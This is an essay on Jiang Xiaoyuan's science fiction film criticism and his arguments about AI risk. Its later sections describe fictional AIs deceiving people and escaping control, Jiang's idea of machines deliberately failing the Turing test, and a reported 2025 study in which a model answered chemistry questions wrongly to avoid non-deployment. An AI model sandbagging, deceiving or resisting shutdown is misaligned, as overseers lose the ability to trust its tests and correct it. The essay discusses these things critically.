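# Jiang Xiaoyuan's science fiction film criticism and what it says about artificial intelligence

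## Jiang Xiaoyuan's guide to science fiction films and how it judges them

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who also reviews science fiction films and novels. He is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he headed the institute for the history of science and scientific culture in 2015. Much of his historical work concerns astronomy. In *耶穌會士與哥白尼學說在華的傳播* (2002), an article on how Jesuit missionaries spread Copernican astronomy in China, Jiang defended the missionaries' choice of Tycho Brahe's model of the heavens, arguing that it was more accurate than Copernicus's at the time. He and Wu Yan wrote a history of the Purple Mountain Observatory, which Wu Hui suggested reading in the context of the whole history of astronomy in *拉着滚动条读历史* (2004). Jiang also criticizes scientific publishing, and he and his colleague Mu Yunqiu have translated an anthology of science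 fiction stories from the journal *Nature*.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University Press published *Jiang Xiaoyuan's Guide to Science Fiction Films* (江晓原科幻电影指南) in 2015. On 30 August 2017 the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) ran two of the book's verdicts, on *War of the Worlds* and *Star Wars*, under a headline about science fiction blockbusters that had met with criticism. A trainee reporter, Wang Xiaoli, arranged the text from the book. That year's summer season had opened with the fifth *Transformers* film and closed with Luc Besson's *Valerian*, and Chinese critics were complaining about both. Jiang's two pieces are short and opinionated, and state outright what he wants from the genre.

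### The two tests

Jiang usually hopes for two things from a science fiction film. He wants the plot to form what he calls a platform for thought (思想平台), meaning a story that prompts new and unusual thinking. He also wants the film to stretch the viewer's imagination, though visual shock is enough for him here. He admits that this may be only his own prejudice but thinks it is somewhat reasonable.

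*The Matrix*, which Jiang rates highly, illustrates what a platform for thought might be. A 2015 article in *Wenhui Bao* highlighted two of the questions the film raises: whether people should prefer a grim reality or a virtual paradise, and whether technology is a blessing or a shackle. Neither has a technical answer, so viewers can argue about them without knowing how the machines in the film work or whether such machines could exist.

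Jiang takes the same approach to a novel in *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* (2012), whose title means roughly "good can bear evil fruit, and evil can have good causes". The review discusses 与吾同在, by Wang Jinkang, one of China's leading science fiction writers, in which God turns out to be an extraterrestrial. Jiang uses this twist to introduce the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why alien civilisations, if they exist, haven't shown up by now. He then describes one proposed solution, which he credits to Ball: advanced aliens have set the Earth aside as a kind of zoo, and avoid contact so that humanity can evolve undisturbed. Jiang sums the book up as philosophy, suspense and subversion.

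Neither test includes scientific accuracy. This is notable for a historian of science, and it sets Jiang apart from critics who treat science fiction as a branch of science education. Those critics don't necessarily believe in scientism, the view that science is always good and can answer every question worth asking. But the educational view suits people who do, because if science is always good, the best a film can do is explain it correctly and make people want more of it. Many Chinese readers formed their taste on American science fiction of the 1940s and 1950s, much of which is strongly scientistic. Jiang's first test makes room for technology criticism, which is argument about whether anyone should develop a technology and what harm that could do, rather than how to build it.

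### *War of the Worlds* and *Star Wars*

Jiang reviewed the *War of the Worlds* starring Tom Cruise, in which a father flees an alien invasion with his two children. He complains that it has turned into a disaster film, or even an ordinary drama, filled with the father's love for his family, the son's adolescent rebellion and the mental anguish of survivors in the ruins. Jiang notes drily that the film hints the father could have been an excellent soldier, but with children to look after he never contributes much to the peace of mankind. He asks why all this should occupy a film that ought to be science fiction, and whether people buy a ticket for one hoping for the same things they want from a drama.

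Jiang concludes that the film offers almost nothing on either test. It has no depth because it doesn't explore any idea. Its characters only run through rubble, which leaves little room for imagination or even much visual impact.

The second half of that verdict is surprisingly severe, given how low Jiang Xiaoyuan's standard is. The first half assumes that family feeling leaves a film less room for thought, and *Solaris* is a counterexample. In the main essay on the same page of *Wenhui Bao*, Jiang Zhenyu (a different writer, then a doctoral student of science fiction at Beijing Normal University) reports that critics credit Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Andrei Tarkovsky's *Solaris* with setting the genre's upper limit. In *Solaris* a scientist on a distant station meets a dead loved one, and much of the film's strangeness comes from private grief. Jiang Xiaoyuan can fairly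 make a narrower criticism of *War of the Worlds*, that the family's troubles would be much the same in a flood or an earthquake and that the invaders give the father no thought he could not have had without them.

*Star Wars* easily passes one of Jiang's two tests and fails the other. He calls it a landmark in the history of science fiction film on visual impact alone, since it immediately raised the visual standard. He thinks the first *Star Trek* film, released two years later in 1979, still looks as if *Star Wars* had never been made.

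Yet Jiang also calls *Star Wars* a landmark "without thought". He contrasts it with *The Matrix*, *2001* and *Blade Runner*, which he thinks contain a great deal of thought. *Star Wars* tells the story of a dynasty's rise and fall and of a young hero growing up. Its concepts are flat, with good and evil clearly marked, and a thirteen-year-old can easily grasp them. He says the film cannot make its audience think about anything, but it became a landmark because it is so good at exciting their imagination.

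This charge is stronger on good and evil than on ease of understanding. One can explain the premise of *The Matrix* to a thirteen-year-old in a sentence. But when a story settles from the start who is right, viewers have nothing left to decide, and a film needs an open question to be a platform for thought.

The two verdicts also show that Jiang Xiaoyuan does not combine his tests into one score, since he can call the same film both empty of ideas and important. He gives films some credit for spectacle, but other Chinese writers on the subject have been less forgiving. The 2015 article in *Wenhui Bao* treated spectacle as part of the problem, complaining that films now used it to repackage old material. Its main example was *Jupiter Ascending*, by the makers of *The Matrix*. The later film again shows humans living as livestock, this time under aliens instead of machines, but according to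 the article it leaves no room for reflection, and users of the Chinese review site Douban rated it 5.6 out of 10. Jiang Zhenyu holds *Star Wars* partly responsible for the trend. He writes that George Lucas first meant it for schoolchildren, and that after its success the label "science fiction" became an excuse for expensive productions with grand scenery and feeble plots.

### Why a historian of science reads science fiction

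Jiang came to the genre partly through his profession. He told The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news outlet, that he and Mu Yunqiu had set out to study science fiction as part of the history of science. They then noticed its odd connection with *Nature*, which printed science fiction stories, and turned to the journal. This was provocative in China, where a paper in the journal could bring a large reward. In *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* (2017), a lecture against what he saw as the worship of journal citation scores, Jiang recalled that a single *Nature* paper had once brought its author 250,000 to 300,000 yuan from the Chinese Academy of Sciences or certain universities.

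*Nature* began in 1869 as a magazine to bring scientific results to the public. Its connection with science fiction goes back to its first editor, the astronomer Norman Lockyer, who published work by the novelist H. G. Wells and reviewed science fiction himself. Lockyer's successor, Richard Gregory, reviewed four science fiction novels and ran many articles that examined science and technology critically. By Mu's count, the journal published 26 pieces by Wells, 36 reviews of his books and 17 other articles connected with him.

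Historians can use this as evidence about science as well as literature, since it shows what working scientists read and worried about. It does not show that scientists gave novelists any authority. Wells longed to join the Royal Society and took a doctorate after turning seventy in the hope of recognition, but the Society never admitted him. Jiang told The Paper this story to argue that publishing in *Nature* brought no scholarly standing at the time.

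In 1999 *Nature* opened a regular column, "Futures", for original stories of 850 to 950 words. Its editors wrote in an editorial that science fiction does more than entertain. They said it lets writers express their concerns about the present, and that writers may understand better than scientists how technical change will affect people's lives. The column covers most of the genre's usual themes, including space travel, cloning and global warming.

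Jiang spoke to Liu Liyuan just after he and Mu had finished translating their anthology of *Nature* stories. Liu's article, *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"), first appeared in *Wenhui Bao* in April 2015 and then in a magazine for the World Robot Conference. About ten of the stories concern artificial intelligence, and Liu (2015) describes most of these as ending absurdly and hinting at unease. Jiang concluded from the collection that Western science fiction writers and researchers at the frontier seem to have reached an unwritten agreement that fiction is the place to question research and imagine the bad futures it may bring. He said the authors in *Nature* were following the current Western fashion.

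Jiang uses three terms from that conversation whenever he discusses intelligent machines. He uses "strong AI" for a machine about as intelligent as a human in all areas, and "super" AI, or superintelligence, for one far more intelligent than any human. In 2015 he placed existing systems below both and thought strong AI might be decades away, but he already considered AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humanity was doing. The third term is the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people conversing with it can tell it from a human.

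### How far the genre questions research

Jiang was right to word his claim about an unwritten agreement cautiously, because a translated selection cannot show how common the uneasy tone is in the column as a whole. Another anthology drawn from "Futures", Henry Gee's collection of one hundred pieces in English, suggests more variety. *Futures from Nature*, the Publishers Weekly review of that book, describes "what if" premises that may be wondrous, devastating or simply mind-boggling. One story explores the human need for love, and another, Paul McAuley's "Meat", criticizes how people twist technology to immoral ends.

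*Nature*'s instructions to contributors also count against Jiang's claim. He told The Paper that the journal prefers "hard" science fiction, which builds on current science and works out its imagined technology in some detail, and does not want pure fantasy, stream of consciousness or horror. Jiang takes this as a sign that the editors care most about prediction. Readers who share that interest judge a story by how well its technical details match what scientists and engineers later achieve. The instructions do not refute Jiang, since a hard science fiction story can still question research. But the journal is looking for a different quality from the one he values, and a correct forecast would not help a film pass either of his tests.

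The films Jiang marks down are a further difficulty because, if the unwritten agreement exists, some of the most popular films in the genre don't follow it. In *War of the Worlds*, the danger comes from space and has nothing to do with human research. In *Star Wars*, the Empire builds a weapon that can destroy a planet, and the heroes are fighting the Empire. Everyone, including Jiang, counts both films as science fiction, but neither criticizes research.

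Nie Xinru (2020) argues in *科幻亚类型“美国式科幻片”新论* that science fiction films traditionally take the ominous consequences of technology, or some anxiety about it, as their central theme, which is close to Jiang's view. But Nie distinguishes a group of films made in the United States, which he calls "American-style" science fiction, that separate technology from the people who use it and mostly criticize whoever holds power. He suggests several possible causes, including American optimism about technology, pragmatist philosophy and the country's pursuit of hegemony abroad. *Star Wars* seems to fit this pattern, and so does "Meat", judging by the reviewer's description, even though it appeared in *Nature*. Jiang's claim therefore holds best for one strong tradition within the genre, which is the one he likes.

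A film that expresses fear of science is not necessarily a platform for thought either. An essay in the online science fiction magazine Strange Horizons accuses Hollywood of making films in which "reason sleeps", including *The Thing From Another World* (1951) and *Independence Day* (1996). According to the essay, such films show a hatred of scientists, reject technology as inhuman and, at worst, spread the fears they dramatise. A film of this kind casts doubt on research, but if it only confirms a fear its audience already had, it prompts no new thinking and fails Jiang's first test.

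## Jiang's readings of films about intelligent machines

Jiang's most specific remarks on films about intelligent machines come from his conversation with Liu in April 2015. He discussed two films, *Lucy* and *Eagle Eye*, and a television series, *Person of Interest*, giving each a few sentences at most. He used them to explain how real machines could become dangerous, and did not review them or rate them on his two tests. His remarks are therefore fairly easy to check by seeing whether each plot contains the danger he describes.

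### *Lucy* and the step to superintelligence

The heroine of Luc Besson's *Lucy* (2014) is human, an American student. A gang in Taipei hides a packet of a new drug inside her body so that she can smuggle it to Europe. The packet leaks, and she gains the use of more and more of her brain. Within about a day she can control electronic signals, other people's bodies and finally time. She then turns into a kind of supercomputer and disappears.

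Jiang told Liu that Lucy's development illustrates the transition from strong AI to superintelligence, even though the film is a fantasy about the human brain. Her knowledge expands rapidly once she crosses a certain threshold, and he expected the same of machines. He cited forecasts for this transition ranging from two to thirty years, and said everyone agreed it would be very fast. He thought that if humans lost control, they would begin to lose it at the strong AI stage and have none left at the superintelligence stage.

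The forecasts agree less than Jiang claims. Governments would have time to notice what was happening, argue about it and pass laws if the process took thirty years, but they might not have time if it took two. *Lucy* isn't evidence for either figure, since Besson had to fit the whole process into an 89-minute thriller.

The film also gives the wrong cause for Lucy's growth. Liu reports that people usually expect a fast transition because a machine as intelligent as a human could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, while humans have to wait for biological evolution. This prospect worried the physicist Stephen Hawking. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* Liu also discusses, adds that such a machine would combine human intelligence with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share knowledge. Lucy's mind grows because of the drug, not because she redesigns herself,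 and to go further she has to collect the packets that other smugglers are carrying. Anyone who controlled the supply could have stopped her, whereas the self-improving machine in Hawking's argument would have no such supply to cut off.

*Lucy* relies on the false idea that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and the Scientific American blog post *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence* cites it as a film built on a "fundamentally stupid premise". This need not count against the film for Jiang, as neither of his tests requires accuracy. According to *Wenhui Bao*, *Chappie*, a 2015 film about a robot that learns, accurately showed how AI would evolve but had nothing new in its treatment of the ethics. By Jiang's standards, an inaccurate film that starts an argument is worth more than an accurate one that doesn't. Still, *Lucy* gives viewers no reason to believe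 in a sudden leap.

*Lucy* supports Jiang much better on control. As her intelligence grows, Lucy loses her fear, her sense of pain and most of her ordinary concern for others. In a hospital she glances at the scans of a man on the operating table, concludes that the surgeons can't save him, and shoots him so that they will operate on her instead. By the end nobody can stop her. She chooses to leave her knowledge to a group of scientists, but they did nothing to secure that outcome and could not have prevented a worse one. They have no say in what happens, unlike the characters in films where people fight back against a machine that attacks them.

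### *Eagle Eye*, *Person of Interest* and Asimov's limit

Jiang's other two examples belong to a single argument, which starts with an idea from Isaac Asimov, the American writer known for his robot stories. As Jiang recalls, Asimov wrote that a robot's intelligence has a hard limit. A human-shaped body has limited room for computer parts, and engineers can only make those parts so small, so the robot can carry only so much computing power.

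Jiang says the internet removes this limit. A connected robot can use computers outside its body, so *V* becomes the combined volume of all the machines it can reach. Once most of the thinking happens elsewhere, the robot contributes only its senses and limbs, which might also be available to a network from other sources. Jiang uses *Eagle Eye* as the example for the senses and *Person of Interest* for the limbs.

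In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a young man and a single mother get phone calls from a stranger who seems to see everything they do and orders them across the country. The caller is a Pentagon computer that watches through cameras and phones and can operate traffic lights, trains and cranes. It had advised the president to call off an air strike because the target's identity was uncertain. The president went ahead, and Americans died in the reprisals. The computer then decided that the government was a danger to the people and began plotting to kill its leaders.

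Jiang reads *Eagle Eye* as a film about what happens after the internet is connected to cameras. He told Liu that the internet itself would become an artificial intelligence and could do bad things. The film supports the part about cameras well, as the computer's power over the two fugitives depends on tracking them constantly. But the computer is a machine the military built to collect intelligence, not the internet itself. It sits in a chamber under the Pentagon, where people eventually reach it and destroy it. It also has surprisingly little independence, because a technician has locked it out of its own plan and it needs his twin brother, the young man on the phone, to undo the lock in person.

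The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) has a similar premise but a more benign machine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a programmer named Harold Finch builds a system for the US government that predicts terrorist attacks from surveillance data. The system also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch and a former CIA officer use its hints to prevent them. Later, a rival system called Samaritan comes into use without the restraints that Finch built into his own.

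Jiang takes from the series the idea that such a mind needs no robot body or moving parts of its own, because it can order a product and have it assembled, and can make full use of other resources through the hundreds or thousands of computers it controls. This is the most accurate of his three readings, since in these episodes the Machine, as the characters call it, can pay people to do physical work. Finch programmed it to erase its memories every night, so it invents a businessman and founds a company in his name, whose employees type the memories back in each day without knowing what they are. It also arranges for its hardware to be moved out of the government site where officials think they are guarding it.

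An episode from May 2015, less than three weeks after Liu's article, complicates the point. By then the Machine has spread itself through the American power grid, which makes it very unlike a human-shaped robot. When its enemy attacks the grid, Finch's team has to save a compressed core of the Machine on memory chips in a briefcase. A mind without a body still needs hardware and electricity, so Asimov's question of how much will fit into a small space matters again when the power supply is threatened.

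The argument has other gaps. *V* × *d* measures computing, which is not the same as intelligence. Extra computers help only if a program can divide its work among them, and if they are far apart, signal delays slow them down. Asimov also imagined machines that were not bound by this limit. His story "The Last Question" (1956) begins with Multivac, a computer that covers miles of ground, and follows its successors until one no longer occupies ordinary space. The limit Jiang describes held only for robots that had to carry their brains around. The internet now lets a robot, a thief, or a government use a large computer from anywhere. The 2004 film *I, Robot*, which takes its title from Asimov, already uses this idea when a company's central computer takes command of its household robots through their network connection.

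The argument also leaves out motive. It explains how a machine could get the means to do harm, but Jiang says only that it "can" do bad things. *Transcendence*, released in the same year as *Lucy*, has a mind with this kind of reach and a very different purpose. A dying scientist's wife and friend upload his mind to a computer, from which he takes over a vast network and starts to repair the natural environment, but people destroy him anyway. Zhao Yong and Wang Yao (2021), in *会说谎的机器人* ("Robots That Can Lie"), blame this on fear of an unfamiliar kind of being, and point out that the humans defeat him by deceiving him. One can think the humans were right to be afraid, since they had no means of checking his intentions, but they could not infer those intentions from the size of his network.

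### *The Matrix* and the films Jiang ranks with it

*The Matrix* (1999) should be the obvious film for Jiang to discuss at length. A hacker called Neo learns that he has spent his life in a simulation of the year 1999. It is really about two centuries later, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Matrix, The*, a global machine intelligence confines the human race in the simulation and farms it. Neo joins a small group of escaped rebels who go back into the simulation to fight.

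Jiang's assessment of *Star Wars*, printed in *Wenhui Bao*, only ranks the film beside *2001* and *Blade Runner*. It doesn't discuss what the film teaches about machine intelligence, control or deception. A search found no fuller reading by Jiang of the film's machines.

His grouping is still informative, because all three films feature artificial minds in conflict with people and none of them quickly settles who is at fault. In *2001*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills all but one of the crew on a voyage to Jupiter. Zhao and Wang attribute this to something like human emotion. In their account, HAL fears the unknown thing the ship is going to meet, reports a false fault to delay the mission, and turns to murder after it reads the astronauts' lips and learns that they mean to switch it off. But the film also reveals that HAL alone knew the real purpose of the voyage, and in Arthur C. Clarke's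 novel the order to hide that purpose from the crew causes HAL's breakdown, which would place the fault with officials on Earth.

*Blade Runner* concerns manufactured people, called replicants, whom the police can hardly tell from people who were born. They live for four years. A group of them hijacks a ship and returns to Earth to find a way to live longer, and a detective, Deckard, gets the job of killing them. The replicants murder several people, including the head of the company that made them, but they want only the longer life that everyone else in the film already has.

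Zhao and Wang describe the simulation in *The Matrix* as a program that humans developed, but in the film the machines built it. *Wenhui Bao* could call the film's tyrant a machine of humanity's own making because humans built the machines' ancestors. The rebels' leader, Morpheus, doesn't know which side began the war, but he knows that humans blacked out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, after which the machines turned to human bodies for energy. This energy source makes little sense, since a body gives back less energy than its food contains. The story still handles blame rather well, because the humans' most desperate attempt to regain control led to their captivity.

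### *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*

The same search found no text by Jiang on *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina*. *The Terminator* has become loosely associated with him because Liu's article originally had a headline asking whether AI was humanity's "Terminator", but the comparison is Liu's. Liu divides worries about AI into three levels. At the first, people misuse the technology or its defects hurt them. At the second, people leave every decision to computers and lose their independence and their sense that life has meaning. At the third, which Liu finds the most frightening, an AI becomes conscious, turns bad and harms people. Liu mentions the film in discussing this third level.

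James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a military AI that achieves sentience and sees humanity as a threat, according to Reason's 2024 review of the same title. Skynet attacks first with the world's nuclear weapons and then with an army of machines. It sends one of these machines, a killer in human form, back to 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the man who will lead the human resistance.

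In *The Terminator*, the soldier who comes back to protect Sarah tells her that the trouble began with defence computers, which people had connected to everything and trusted to run it all. So this film, too, contains a networked mind that acts through equipment it didn't originally possess. Liu's second worry comes before the third here, because the military had handed over its decisions before Skynet made any of its own.

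*Ex Machina*, which opened in British cinemas in January 2015, is much smaller in scale. Nathan, who owns a search engine company, invites a young employee, Caleb, to his remote house to give a Turing test to a robot called Ava. Ava persuades Caleb that she cares for him and that he must help her escape. She then kills Nathan with the help of another robot and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

Zhao and Wang examine the film closely because they treat lying as a measure of how advanced an AI is. A chat program had already fooled judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, but they argue that this showed nothing about the program's intentions, since it was only carrying out its makers' design. Nathan's test is meant to find out whether Ava can form an intention to deceive. He lets Caleb see her mechanical body from the start, so she can't pass for human and has to win him over anyway. She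 puts on clothes and a wig, and seems weak and sincere. Nathan knows about the escape plan and lets it continue because he wants to observe it.

This may not separate the two cases as cleanly as Zhao and Wang suggest. Nathan locked Ava up, left her one way out and supplied a lonely man for her to use, so he may have designed her aim of escaping as much as the chat program's makers designed its jokes. He did not design the last part, in which she gets past him as well. Jiang also touches on deception in his conversation with Liu, where he imagines rebellious machines agreeing to fail the Turing test so as not to alarm anyone. He does not connect this idea to any film, and Ava does the reverse, escaping by seeming as human as she can.

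### Machines, makers and human dependence

Together, Jiang's three readings suggest a mind that could grow as quickly as Lucy's, see through cameras as in *Eagle Eye*, and get its work done by mail order as in *Person of Interest*. He focuses each time on what the mind can do. He says very little about what it wants or who made it, and nothing about how the story ends.

Most of these films end in ways that would not support Jiang's case. *Wenhui Bao* quotes a foreign critic's summary of the standard plot, in which aliens or humanity's own inventions rule over people until somebody rebels and uses superior technology to win back control. The newspaper adds that the bleak future appeals to modern anxieties and the comeback then soothes them. *Eagle Eye* ends with the computer destroyed, and Sarah Connor crushes her pursuer in a factory press, though nobody defeats Lucy or Ava. Jiang could fairly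 reply that studios like victories and that a happy ending is not evidence about real machines. But studios also like frightening machines, so the threat earlier in the film is no better as evidence. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, goes further in *阐释的偏差* and accuses such films of causing needless panic.

The works differ most in whom they blame. *The Terminator* comes closest to blaming the machine, which decides on its own to exterminate humanity. *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner* mostly blame the makers, who create a mind and then imprison it or design it to die early. *Person of Interest* also blames makers, but more gently, by contrasting a system whose maker worried about its power with one whose owners mainly wanted to use it.

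*Eagle Eye* belongs with the films in which people are to blame, and Jiang's reading of it departs further from the film than his other readings do. Its computer turns on the government after the president ignores good advice, and it uses surveillance powers that officials had already given it. The film resembles the "American-style" films that Nie Xinru describes, which criticize whoever holds power. When Jiang says that the internet itself would become an intelligence, he leaves out the Pentagon and turns a story about something a government built into one about what a technology might do unaided. His version is more alarming, since voters can replace a government, but it is harder to draw from the film.

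Jiang does not mention human dependence, the second of Liu's three worries, in his discussion of these three works, though it matters a good deal in *The Matrix*. Cypher, one of the rebels, knows exactly what the machines have done to him. But he is so tired of cold rooms and bad food that he betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life back inside the simulation, and he asks the machines to erase his memory.

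## Jiang's arguments about real AI and the scientists' replies

Jiang made his main claims about real AI in the 2015 conversation with Liu, where he brought up *Lucy* and *Eagle Eye*, and at a public round table in Shanghai on 8 July 2017. The other speakers at the round table were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University. Both times, Jiang argued from analogies, imagined cases and a game on his own computer, and offered no technical results. The scientists mostly replied by pointing out what machines could not yet do. Machines can now do much of it, so it is clearer than it was then who was right in some of these exchanges.

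### Whether a creation can surpass its creator

In 2015, quite a few people believed that AI could never exceed human intelligence. Liu explains that, in their view, people build AI to imitate humans, and an imitator cannot surpass what it imitates. Jiang replied that no theorem says a created thing cannot surpass its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He accepted that machines were still far behind but rejected the word "never", because nobody can know in advance when a breakthrough will come.

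Jiang is right about the logic, but children are a poor example because parents don't design their children's brains. A chess program that beats its own programmer would be a better one. The lack of a theorem also doesn't settle how likely such machines are or how soon they might arrive, and some AI researchers were tired of confident answers to those questions. In June 2015 William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") whether the idea of a coming superintelligence was science or junk science. He was complaining about a popular blog post, translated into Chinese that February, whose hand-drawn charts were not based on real data.

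Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, gave Liu a more careful objection. He agreed that AI can learn, but said it could do so only within its program and the field its makers choose, because software does not think and a person always has to write it. He also thought machines could never have inspiration, the moment when a single piece of information makes everything clear. He argued that computers outperform people when the goal is fixed, as in typing or calculation, but cannot match them when the standard is a moral value. He added that even a machine that beat one person was unlikely to exceed the combined wisdom of a society.

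Wei made a similar argument in his lecture before the round table, which *Wenhui Bao* (2017) later printed. He gave the audience a traditional school problem in which a cage holds chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs in all, and the task is to find how many there are of each. A computer solves the equations instantly, but Wei said it would certainly break down if given the problem in words. A month earlier, a program from Chengdu had scored 105 on the mathematics paper of China's college entrance examination, and he blamed many of its lost marks on questions of this kind. Any current chatbot can read the problem and answer that there are five of each.

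Li's claim about inspiration has held up no better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise programs, and keeps those that score best on automatic tests. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven, so applying it twice to four-by-four matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. By the team's account, nobody had improved on 49 in this setting for 56 years. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, nevertheless told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI systems could not discover knowledge of their own. According to iFeng Technology (2026), he said they mainly take human knowledge and return it.

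AlphaEvolve's result favours Jiang over both Li and Sutton. The program found something that its makers did not know and a whole research community had failed to find, which also weakens Li's point about combined wisdom. The result still fits Li's claim that machines win when the goal is fixed, because the task had a fixed goal and a definite way to check the answer. A mathematical result cannot show whether a machine can judge by values.

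Few prominent researchers now argue that machines will never match human intelligence. In July 2025 the AI scientist Toby Walsh collected forecasts of when they would, in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* The forecasts ranged from Elon Musk's guess of 2026 to Gary Marcus's "10 or 100 years from now". Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics on the list, expected it to take several more decades.

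### The chess program

Jiang's best evidence in 2015 came from a chess program on his own computer. The program kept learning from expert games on the internet, and as it improved he won less and less. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases did not contain. With this one line he raised his win rate from under 20 percent to 70 percent.

The story supports Li. The program had learned a great deal but kept losing to the same trick because nobody had programmed a response to tricks outside its records. Jiang saw that its makers could easily fix this by adding a rule to learn from the opponent after several losses. He then asked whether a program could produce such a rule without anyone having planned it. He said that this would show that AI could learn autonomously, and that it would be frightening. He admitted that the idea was speculative and hard to support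 with evidence. He worried more that people might not recognise the change when it came, and that it might be too late once the signs were obvious.

Jiang is distinguishing between learning new moves by a procedure that somebody wrote and learning to change the procedure itself. Li's answer covers the first kind of learning well, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, is an example of it. Wei explained in his lecture that AlphaGo trained on old game records and on games against itself, keeping moves that worked and rejecting those that lost. AlphaGo therefore didn't depend on a database alone, but its designers chose the training method.

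The Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to what Jiang had in mind. An engineer quoted by Xinmin Weekly (2025) compares its training to a teacher setting problems. The model answers each problem many times, a set of rules scores the answers, and the training adjusts the model to favour high-scoring answers. The model kept improving without any examples labelled by people, and it began to recheck its first attempts, which its makers called an "aha moment".

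The engineer's claim that this needed no human participation is too strong, because people chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules. Still, nobody programmed in the habit of rechecking failed attempts, which is close to a rule to learn from defeat. The result supports Jiang's view that useful procedures can appear unplanned. It counts against his worry that people would overlook them, at least in this instance, since DeepSeek noticed the change and published it with some pride.

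Huang Tiejun, who builds AI systems and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in June 2026 that AI could feasibly improve itself but that people could not control the process. He added that he did not want to exaggerate the danger, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). His claim about uncontrollable self-improvement is very close to what Jiang feared.

### Failing the Turing test on purpose

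At the round table, Jiang repeated his idea that rebellious machines would agree to fail the Turing test. A machine that hides its ability gets the same result as one that has none, so the many programs that failed the test in 2015 were not evidence for or against his idea.

Later programs passed the Turing test. Dana Mackenzie wrote in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries* (2023) that many users thought ChatGPT had passed it and made it obsolete. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a proper trial in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

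The model passed openly and because somebody asked it to, contrary to Jiang's prediction. He may also have overestimated the test's value as a warning. Deng Ketao and Zhang Guihong argue in *机器智能何以可能* ("How Machine Intelligence Is Possible") that Turing never claimed that passing the test would make a machine intelligent. If they are right, a scheming machine would gain little by failing it.

Other kinds of tests have given his suspicion more support. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that checks AI systems for deception, reported that models misbehaved less when they recognised a situation as a test. One model deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score would prevent it from being deployed. These results support the point that matters most to Jiang, that people cannot take a machine's test results at face value. But the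 researchers had planted the information about chemistry, and they could read the model's intention in its written reasoning. They also found only one model protecting its own prospects, which falls far short of showing a pact among machines.

A machine needs some reason to hide, and the sceptics of 2015 had another reply on this point. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university who had trained in computing, divided the mind into knowledge, feeling and will. He told Liu that IBM's Watson had beaten the best American quiz players, yet nobody mistook it for a complete person. People also decide by feeling and will, which depend on things like religious belief and social background, and Chen doubted that anyone could turn these into an algorithm. He was less reassuring about knowledge, saying that nobody could control what values an AI would form from the mass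 of human writing.

At a 2025 event reported by Fudan University, a speaker named Rhee made a similar case against fears of superintelligence, arguing that goals grow out of a being's lived experience. Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who also spoke, listed ways an AI's goals can go wrong that do not depend on lived experience. One is instrumental convergence, in which very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. The chemistry test looks like a small example. A model can do its task only if people keep using it, so avoiding retirement becomes useful whether or not the model feels anything.

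Jiang answered Chen's point differently. He thought that emotion might appear once a system became complex enough, and that a chat program able to soothe customers must already understand something about feelings. But understanding feelings is different from having them, and Jiang's warning does not depend on machines having them.

### Raising a tiger

The round table took place about six weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, before an audience of more than 300. Jiang reminded Wei that a slide in his lecture had said the law could not assign guilt for driverless cars' accidents, and asked what Wei thought he could do about such harms. Wei replied that researchers still understood these harms poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw no problem with that, and Wei agreed there was one.

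Wei then gave an example that supported Jiang's argument. Cameras can confuse traffic lights with other red and green objects, he said, so a designer might put every junction's signal on a website for cars to check. Anyone who hacked the website could cause crashes, but a designer would try it anyway because nobody had done it before. Jiang thanked him for a vivid answer.

Jiang compared this attitude to raising a tiger, from a Chinese saying about bringing trouble on oneself. He said people reassure themselves that the tiger is small and nowhere near eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the danger first and then decide whether to raise a tiger. According to *Wenhui Bao*'s record of the discussion, Wei answered that while the risks were small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically challenging or feasible.

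When Jiang compares AI to a young tiger, he assumes what he has to prove, because nobody knows whether AI will grow dangerous. But his point about timing holds without the comparison. A technology becomes harder to give up as more people depend on it, and Wei did not say how researchers would recognise when the risks were no longer small.

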